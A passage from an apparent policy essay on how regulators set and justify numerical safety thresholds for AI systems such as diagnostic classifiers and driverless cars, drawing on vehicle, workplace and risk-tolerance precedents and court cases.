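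This also answers the legal objection that a company has to know what the rule requires, because the company knows the whole list and only the draw is secret. The drawback is that two cars face different tests, and one may be harder. European regulators accepted this drawback after the diesel scandal, when they added a test on public roads to the one in the laboratory. Traffic, hills and weather made the results vary, so the regulators at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Less predictable tests tend to need looser limits or more repetitions.

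Fully secret tests suit scans and other recorded data better than cars, because a laboratory can run thousands of hidden recordings through a system cheaply. But repeated attempts make even a secret test easier to pass. A classifier exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, so a developer who submits 20 such versions, each tested on fresh scans, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the laboratory reuses its scans, the developer can also use each result to learn what they contain. The laboratory should limit the number of attempts and replace the scans regularly. It could publish the old ones so that developers who failed can find out why.

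Random selection does not help with conditions missing from the list, as reflective strips would have been before someone at IIHS thought of them.

### Drift and planned updates

Drift is a change in a system's input data, or in how those data relate to the right answer, that makes the system less accurate than it was at approval. One of the six Swiss screening sites changed its mammography machine during the two-year study. If a clinic replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the common cut-off, the share of cancers the program detects would fall from about nine in ten to two in three, even though its code had not changed.

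Diseases and treatments change too. James Zou, one of the researchers behind the collapsed-lung experiment, told Stanford HAI that data from before the COVID-19 pandemic might no longer describe American patients well. A system can also change the data later used to retrain it. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records learns not to raise the alert for similar patients.

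Developers can correct drift with updates, but an updated system is no longer the one that the regulator approved. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA, which discourages frequent improvement. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

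For the scan classifier, a plan might allow retraining to add a seventh scanner model. The protocol could require the new version to reach 85% on 1,000 diseased scans from the new scanner and to stay above 85% on the original six. If it failed on any scanner, the manufacturer would have to keep the old version or submit a new application. Because the minimum is fixed, repeated updates can't add up to the gradual decline that a chain of predicates allows.

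Updates have caused few recalls of AI medical devices so far. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes 68 of 162 recalls to software design and only seven to changes in software, with another 37 still under investigation. This suggests that most of the known faults were present when the devices went on sale. But most of the records predate the final guidance on change control plans, and their list of causes doesn't include drift.

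### Limits that trigger action in service

A change control plan governs the changes a manufacturer makes to a system, but does little when the hospital or city where it is used changes. To address those changes, a regulator needs a limit that applies for as long as the system is in use, and a set response if the system crosses it. The response could be to alert the manufacturer, restore the previous version or ban the system's use with a particular scanner.

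Such limits react slowly when failures are rare. Suppose the scan classifier's sensitivity falls from 87% to 75% at a hospital that sees 20 diseased patients a month. The hospital would need about 60 diseased patients, or three months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and the classifier would miss about seven extra cases in that time. Pooling results from ten hospitals would cut the wait to nine days, but only if the fall affects all of them. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

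Errors take longer to detect when the correct diagnosis emerges late. Blum and colleagues had to follow women for a year to find 15 cancers that the initial screening had missed. A clinic could get an earlier warning from the program's own output. With the common cut-off, the program flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machine and 5.0% of those from the Philips one. Among 200 women, that is 47 flagged compared with 10, so requiring the flagged share to stay between 15% and 30% would reveal the problem within days. A share outside that range wouldn't show whether the program was missing cancers, since the women might be healthier, but it would give the clinic a reason to stop and check.

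Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which loses its approval if it collects nothing. Under most monitoring rules, including the UN's yearly reports on automated vehicles, approval stands until someone notices a problem. Lapsing clearances would suit diagnostic software, because hospitals can check its results against later diagnoses. They would suit emergency functions less well, since a telephone network may go years without a flood that would test its AI.

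### Evidence that fixed tests save lives

The small-overlap test also provides some of the best evidence for fixed tests. When it began, about 10% of the vehicles that IIHS tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2023, nearly every vehicle earned a good rating on both sides (IIHS, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023). Teoh and Monfort compared the ratings with real crashes in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (2023). In a frontal crash, the driver of a good-rated vehicle was 12% less likely to die than the driver of a poor-rated one, after adjustment for the vehicle's type and weight and the driver's characteristics. The risk was 11% lower with an acceptable rating and 5% lower with a marginal one.

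The benefit is probably larger in the kind of crash that the test imitates. American crash databases don't identify those crashes, so the comparison had to cover all frontal crashes. However, vehicles with better ratings may also protect their drivers in ways that the test doesn't measure. Even so, the steady rise in protection from poor to good ratings is hard to explain if manufacturers improved only their test results.

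This evidence transfers only partly to AI. A steel frame that holds at 64 km/h will also hold at 60, and the other driver's clothing has no effect on it. The Honda's results under different street lights show that a braking system can behave less consistently. Earlier IIHS research found that, in the field, automatic braking reduces crashes with pedestrians by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, where most of the deaths occur. IIHS responded by giving night-time performance more weight in its ratings.

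To find out how well a threshold for AI predicts harm, researchers would need to link each system's test score to its safety record in use. For braking, they would need the speed at which each car hit the dummy, not just whether the car passed. They would also need the software version, light, weather and type of road user in each crash, and the miles driven with each version. They could then check whether cars that passed easily hit fewer people than cars that barely passed, and whether that advantage persists in conditions the test doesn't cover.

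Such a study needs data on about 1,900 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference in deaths between two equally exposed groups of cars. A national fleet could provide that much data, but a single robotaxi company could not, so its regulator would have to rely on injuries or near misses.

Medicine has even less evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that almost no cleared device has evidence on whether it improves patients' health. The recall studies record whether each device had a clinical study, but not how well it scored in that study. A regulator could start by publishing each device's approval score for every scanner model and asking hospitals to report the same measure a year later.

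## What could justify one number over another

Comparing systems' robustness scores at approval with their later results in use would show how much harm a threshold prevents, but even a regulator with perfect data would have to decide how much harm is acceptable before choosing a number.

Calling a threshold arbitrary can mean two things. A number is legally arbitrary if the regulator can't give reasons for it that a court would accept. It is ethically arbitrary if it rests on a value choice that others could reasonably reject, such as how many false alarms are worth one more detected cancer. Almost every threshold is ethically arbitrary to some degree, because reasonable people weigh such trade-offs differently.

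A threshold can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a regulator requires the scan classifier to be right on 85% of scans overall, and publishes the trials, costs and alternatives it considered. A court would probably uphold the rule, but patients at the third hospital, where the classifier is right on only 71% of scans, could reasonably object that the rule trades their safety for other people's.

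### Reasons that a court would accept

A limit on benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents that can cause leukaemia, failed in the opposite way. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It presumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe, so it set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Dept AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. The lead opinion held that OSHA first had to find that exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk, which it had not done.

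The opinion gave two examples to show what counts as a "significant" risk. A one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the court left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two workers in 30,000 every six years. Over a 45-year working life, that is about one in 2,000, so even the industry's figure was close to the court's example of a significant risk. In 1987 OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million again, this time supported by a risk assessment.

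These reasons don't have to include a cost-benefit comparison unless the law requires one. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a cotton dust limit that OSHA had set without weighing costs against benefits. Both decisions interpret a workplace safety law, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

Vehicle standards have closer precedents. American courts overturn an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) explains what that means. NHTSA had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It expected airbags in 60% of cars, but by 1981 carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, so it withdrew the rule.

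The Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal because NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags alone and had not explained why it didn't require belts that can't be detached. An agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A court can overturn a decision that ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the agency's own evidence, but it may not substitute its own number.

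A regulator therefore also needs reasons to loosen a limit. If NHTSA decided to let cars touch the dummy at up to 10 km/h, as carmakers have asked, it would have to explain what had changed since it rejected that idea in 2024.

#### The truck brakes that failed

In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down a limit on truck brakes even though NHTSA meant well and had specified a precise test. The agency wanted heavy trucks to stop from 60 mph within a set distance without locking their wheels for more than a moment. It first proposed 217 feet and relaxed this in stages to 293. In practice, manufacturers could comply only by fitting stronger front brakes and an antilock device, a small computer on each axle that released the brake when a wheel began to lock.

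The computers often broke down in use, and three spot checks found that 48%, 59% and 65% of them weren't working. A truck with the stronger brakes could skid or jackknife if its computer failed. Greyhound disconnected the devices on its new buses. NHTSA relied partly on tests of three trucks, and in the first year of the standard it had not checked whether any truck complied. The court held that an agency must make reasonably sure that its rule doesn't make the roads more dangerous than before, and struck down the 60 mph limit. NHTSA then stopped enforcing both that limit and the ban on locked wheels.

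In the same judgment, the court distinguished "objective" from "practicable", the two words in the vehicle safety law that matter most for a robustness test. NHTSA defined its test surfaces by a skid number, which measures grip. The court accepted this as objective because identical conditions would give identical results, determined by instruments. But it found the test impracticable because the grip of a real surface changes with use. A manufacturer could never be sure that NHTSA's track matched its own, so it would have to build in a margin. NHTSA replied that it tested on grippier surfaces to compensate, but the court wanted that written into the rule.

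A threshold for AI could fail in the same ways. A braking test "in heavy rain" would need a stated range of rainfall and grip, and the agency would have to check how systems that pass the test behave on the road. An American vehicle standard that let an assessor decide whether a safety case is convincing would be even harder to defend in court, because the court's definition of "objective" excludes compliance that depends on human opinion.

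#### Proportionality in Europe

Under the EU principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. If a regulator required 96% sensitivity, an American court would mainly ask why it chose 96%. A European court would also ask whether 93%, or 90% with a second reader, would protect patients as well with less burden. But European judges give lawmakers wide discretion on technical questions, so they too would rarely replace one defensible number with another.

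The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable". Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets this as a duty to keep reducing risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. He points out that the Act gives no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to work them out. For example, a provider that tolerates a 5-point gap in accuracy between two ethnic groups can't tell from the Act whether the gap is lawful.

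### Ways to choose an acceptable risk

A court checks the reasons for a number but doesn't supply the values behind it. Regulators in other fields have developed several criteria for that:

| Criterion | What it requires | Typical number |
|---|---|---|
| Bands of tolerable risk | No one may bear a risk above a fixed ceiling | For the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate | Up to about 10 times the value of the lives saved |
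| No worse than the existing system | Match or beat what the new system replaces | For American driving, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Add only a little to the lowest natural death rate | A 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Adopt a measure if its benefits exceed its costs | £1.65 million per death avoided, in 2008 |

The bands come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In 1986, an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the ceiling at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a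 million a year as broadly acceptable. People may have to tolerate a risk between these levels, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". For example, the death rate in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was about 1 in 13,000 in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers. Public concern can also outweigh the figures. Britain introduced licences for adventure centres after four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, although the historical risk was low.

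HSE combines a ceiling with a weighing of costs and benefits because each has a weakness when used alone. A ceiling can force regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, while weighing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on what one person may suffer. A third approach, requiring the best available technology, ignores cost. HSE gives the example of a furniture maker who has to keep the workshop as clean as a medicine factory.

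Reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" produces a different risk limit whenever technology or prices change. Suppose an extra sensor for a fleet of driverless taxis would cost £8 million a year and prevent one death a year. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test with a spending limit of £1.65 million per death avoided. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document on chemical plants, mentions a suggested upper factor of 10 for risks near the ceiling. Multiplying the spending limit by 10 would raise it to £16.5 million and make the sensor compulsory. If the sensor's price fell to £1 million a year, it would be required under either method.

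*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that, for new technology, this criterion may require improvements to a system that is already safe enough, or allow a dangerous one if nobody knows a practicable way to make it safer. HSE's ceiling prevents the second problem, since a risk above it is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it.

French engineers call the rule that a new system must be no worse than the old one GAMAB, short for "globalement au moins aussi bon". A related idea for automated driving is a positive risk balance, which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines as causing fewer deaths and injuries than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. That is stricter than beating the average car on the road, which is years old and may lack automatic braking. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations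 of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), two regulations already use human driving as a baseline, UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, but only the EU's rules tie the criteria to the operating domain. Under the EU's rules, a city taxi therefore needn't be judged against drivers on country roads.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists minimum endogenous mortality, which comes from railway engineering, among the criteria from other sectors. Under this criterion, a new technical system may add at most a twentieth of the lowest death rate of any age group. Children of about 5 to 15 have the lowest rate, which the engineers put at 2 in 10,000 a year, so the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. Much of Western Europe has since brought children's death rates below 1 in 10,000, so repeating the calculation today would at least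 halve the limit.

### One taxi fleet, two limits

Suppose that driverless taxis cover 500 million miles a year in an American city of a million people, about a twentieth of the city's traffic, and that the risk falls evenly on all residents. If the taxis must be no more dangerous than human drivers, they may cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about five deaths a year. If they may add at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year for each resident, they may cause ten deaths a year, or 2 per 100 million miles, which is nearly twice the rate for human drivers.

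The result reverses if the taxis take over all 10 billion miles driven in the city:

| Criterion | Limit at 500 million miles a year | Limit at 10 billion miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
| At most 1 in 100,000 added risk a year | 2 deaths per 100 million miles | 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles |

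The taxis would now have to be about eleven times safer than human drivers to meet the mortality criterion. Junietz, Steininger and Winner, who applied risk criteria from other fields to road traffic, also conclude that the acceptable risk depends on which group bears it and on the share of vehicles that are automated.

HSE's ceiling for the public would allow 100 deaths a year in this city. Human drivers would cause about 109 if they drove all 10 billion miles, so ordinary American driving slightly exceeds what HSE would tolerate from an industrial plant. People accept more risk from an activity they control and benefit from, but it isn't obvious whether a pedestrian should accept the same risk from a taxi company.

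Both limits in the table are defensible. The comparison with human drivers protects people from a change for the worse, and the mortality criterion keeps a new source of danger from growing too large. More data about the taxis won't settle which limit to use, so a regulator who prefers one has to justify that preference.

### What regulators have done, and who should decide

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries choose acceptable levels of risk. It describes three main methods. Some regulators look at the risks people already take, for example by driving, some copy other industries, and some compare costs and benefits.

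Most regulators seem to have copied their numbers from others. This may explain why many use the same limit of one in a million a year for the death of an individual. They agree much less about large accidents. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. A regulator can therefore find a precedent for almost any number in that range, and copying one is a weak justification unless the activity it was set for has similar benefits and similar victims.

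Koessler and colleagues found few systematic cost-benefit analyses. Shipping is the main exception, though its regulators also borrowed from another industry. They calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Using revenue this way for AI would leave out much of the benefit, such as the value of a diagnosis that a rural clinic could never have made before.

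Some regulators give large accidents more weight than their death tolls alone would justify. The Dutch nuclear limit allows an accident that kills 10 people at most once every 100,000 years, and one that kills ten times as many must be 100 times rarer. A telecoms regulator could use a similar rule for AI that controls a whole country's network, because cutting off emergency calls everywhere at once is worse than the same number of failed calls spread over a year.

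Koessler and colleagues focus mainly on general-purpose AI and dangers such as biological weapons. They recommend that risk limits inform decisions about such systems but not determine them, because nobody can yet estimate those risks reliably. Unreliable estimates are less of a problem for a diagnostic system than for a national telecommunications network during a flood.

They also argue that regulators should set the limits in advance, since companies have an incentive to accept risks that fall on other people. Justice Rehnquist went further in the benzene case. He thought Congress had to make the choice itself, and would have struck down part of the law because it gave OSHA no indication of how safe was safe enough. The same criticism fits the AI Act's "appropriate level" of robustness. Legislatures can't set a required sensitivity for every disease, but they could at least say whether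 a new system must match existing care or keep added risk below a fixed level.

### The cost of strictness

A stricter limit usually prevents one kind of error by allowing more of another. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 have a disease. A system with 90% sensitivity finds 45 of them. If a regulator raises the minimum sensitivity to 96%, the developer can comply by lowering the score at which the system raises an alarm. The system then finds 48. But if this change lowers specificity from 95% to 90%, false alarms rise from about 500 to 1,000.

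| Minimum sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 45 of 50 | 498 | 8.3% |
| 96% | 90% | 48 of 50 | 995 | 4.6% |

The stricter limit adds about 166 false alarms for each extra case it catches. It is worthwhile only if missing a case is more than 166 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true if a false alarm means a second photograph of the eye and a missed case means blindness. It is less likely if every alarm leads to a biopsy and the missed disease grows slowly.

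The ratio also depends on how common the disease is. In a specialist clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients have it, the same change finds 120 more cases and adds 400 false alarms, or about three for each extra case. A limit that makes sense there could do harm in general screening, even for the same system. If the regulator also set a minimum for specificity, it would still have to choose both values.

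#### Accuracy against resistance to attack

Minimum levels of resistance to attack involve a similar trade-off. A neural network uses any pattern that improves its accuracy, even a very faint one. Suppose that the shape of a road sign is enough to identify it 90% of the time, and that hundreds of faint details in colour and texture together raise this to 98%. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly can reverse all the faint details at once but can't change the shape. Training the network against such attacks teaches it to ignore those details, so it becomes harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary signs.

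In *PRBench*, the network trained to resist attacks was 11 percentage points less accurate on clean photographs than the ordinary network, but the ordinary network got nothing right under a strong attack. If the trained network kept 50% accuracy under attack, it would make fewer errors overall only if attackers altered more than about 18% of all photographs. If an error caused by an attacker did 100 times as much harm as any other error, the break-even point would fall to about one photograph in 450.

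A hospital that controls its own scanners may never reach even that rate, but a face recognition system at a border might, because the people with the most reason to deceive it will seek it out. A regulator who ignored the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs could repeat the mistake in *Paccar*.

#### Waiting for near-perfect cars

Strict limits can also cause deaths by keeping useful systems off the market. In *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated hundreds of possible futures, with different assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Allowing the cars at 10% saved more lives in nearly all of them, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

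Simple arithmetic shows where the result comes from. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If cars that are 10% safer do a fifth of the driving, they save 800 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer would save 7,200. Suppose these better cars will be ready in ten years under either policy. Over 12 years, introducing the first cars now saves 8,000 more lives than waiting, all in the first ten years.

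The calculation is sensitive to what early introduction does to later progress:

| Policy | When the better cars arrive | Lives saved in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the better cars | After 10 years | 14,400 |
| Start now, and experience speeds up progress | After 8 years | 35,200 |
| Start now, and a scandal slows progress | After 12 years | 9,600 |

Kalra and Groves expect cars to improve faster once they are in wide use, because companies learn from the miles the cars drive. Critics can reply that companies also learn from simulation and from test cars with safety drivers, and that a few horrifying crashes could set the technology back by years. In this example, a two-year delay is enough to make waiting the better policy. The model also compares total deaths, so cars that saved many passengers but killed more cyclists would look like a success.

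A more practical problem is that no regulator could confirm a 10% improvement in advance. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 11 billion miles was for demonstrating a 20% reduction in deaths, and demonstrating a 10% reduction would take several times as many. A rule that admits cars at "10% safer" would therefore admit some that are worse than human drivers. A 75% margin is much easier to verify, which is a reason to set a strict threshold even without demanding perfection.

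The choice matters less now that Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers where they operate. Requiring a 75% reduction in injuries would not obviously keep those cars off the road, but it would still matter for a new company whose cars are only slightly better than human drivers. The case for letting that company start is also weaker than in 2017, because its cars might replace rides in safer driverless taxis instead of trips with human drivers.

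### What a regulator would have to publish

Critics can challenge a number only if they can see how the regulator reached it. A company or patient who disagrees with the FDA's unexplained limits for glucose monitors has no reasoning to dispute. NHTSA explains its vehicle standards at length, so carmakers could use the agency's own test results to argue against its braking rule.

For the screening system, a published justification could be quite short. The figures here are invented, apart from those that follow from the example above:

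| What to publish | Entry for the screening system |
|---|---|
| Limit | At least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity |
| Criterion | Patients must do no worse than with the doctors who screen them now |
| Evidence | Those doctors find 88% of cases, with a 95% interval of 84% to 91% |
| Value judgement | Finding one more case is worth up to 100 false alarms |
| Alternative rejected | 96% sensitivity, because each extra case would cost 166 false alarms |
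| Who bears the errors | Results for each scanner model, age group and ethnic group |
| Test | The procedure, with the permitted variation in every condition |
| Revision | A review after three years, or sooner if a product reaches 96% sensitivity with at least 93% specificity |

Regulators leave out the entry on value judgement more often than any other. When it is included, a patients' group that thinks a missed case is 200 times as bad as a false alarm can show that the minimum should be 96%, and a group worried about unnecessary biopsies can argue for a ratio of 50. Neither group has to claim that the regulator got its facts wrong. The regulator can respond with surveys of patients or evidence about what happens to people after a false alarm.

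The revision entry follows from the same ratio. At 96% sensitivity and 93% specificity, each extra case detected would mean about 66 false alarms, within the 100 the regulator accepts, so the minimum should rise. If nobody writes down such a condition in advance, companies that already meet the old minimum have good reason to defend it.

Revising a limit also requires data from systems in use. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court suggested that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests even where exposure was below the permitted level. The results would show whether OSHA's assumptions were right and could give it grounds to lower the limit later. HSE also plans to review its decisions after a suitable interval, partly because new technology can make old good practice inadequate. For AI, the regulator could require hospitals to report missed cases and false alarms for each scanner,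 and publish the totals beside the original estimates. If doctors found 93% of cases, or false alarms led to more biopsies than expected, anyone could see which entry in the table was wrong and recalculate the limit.
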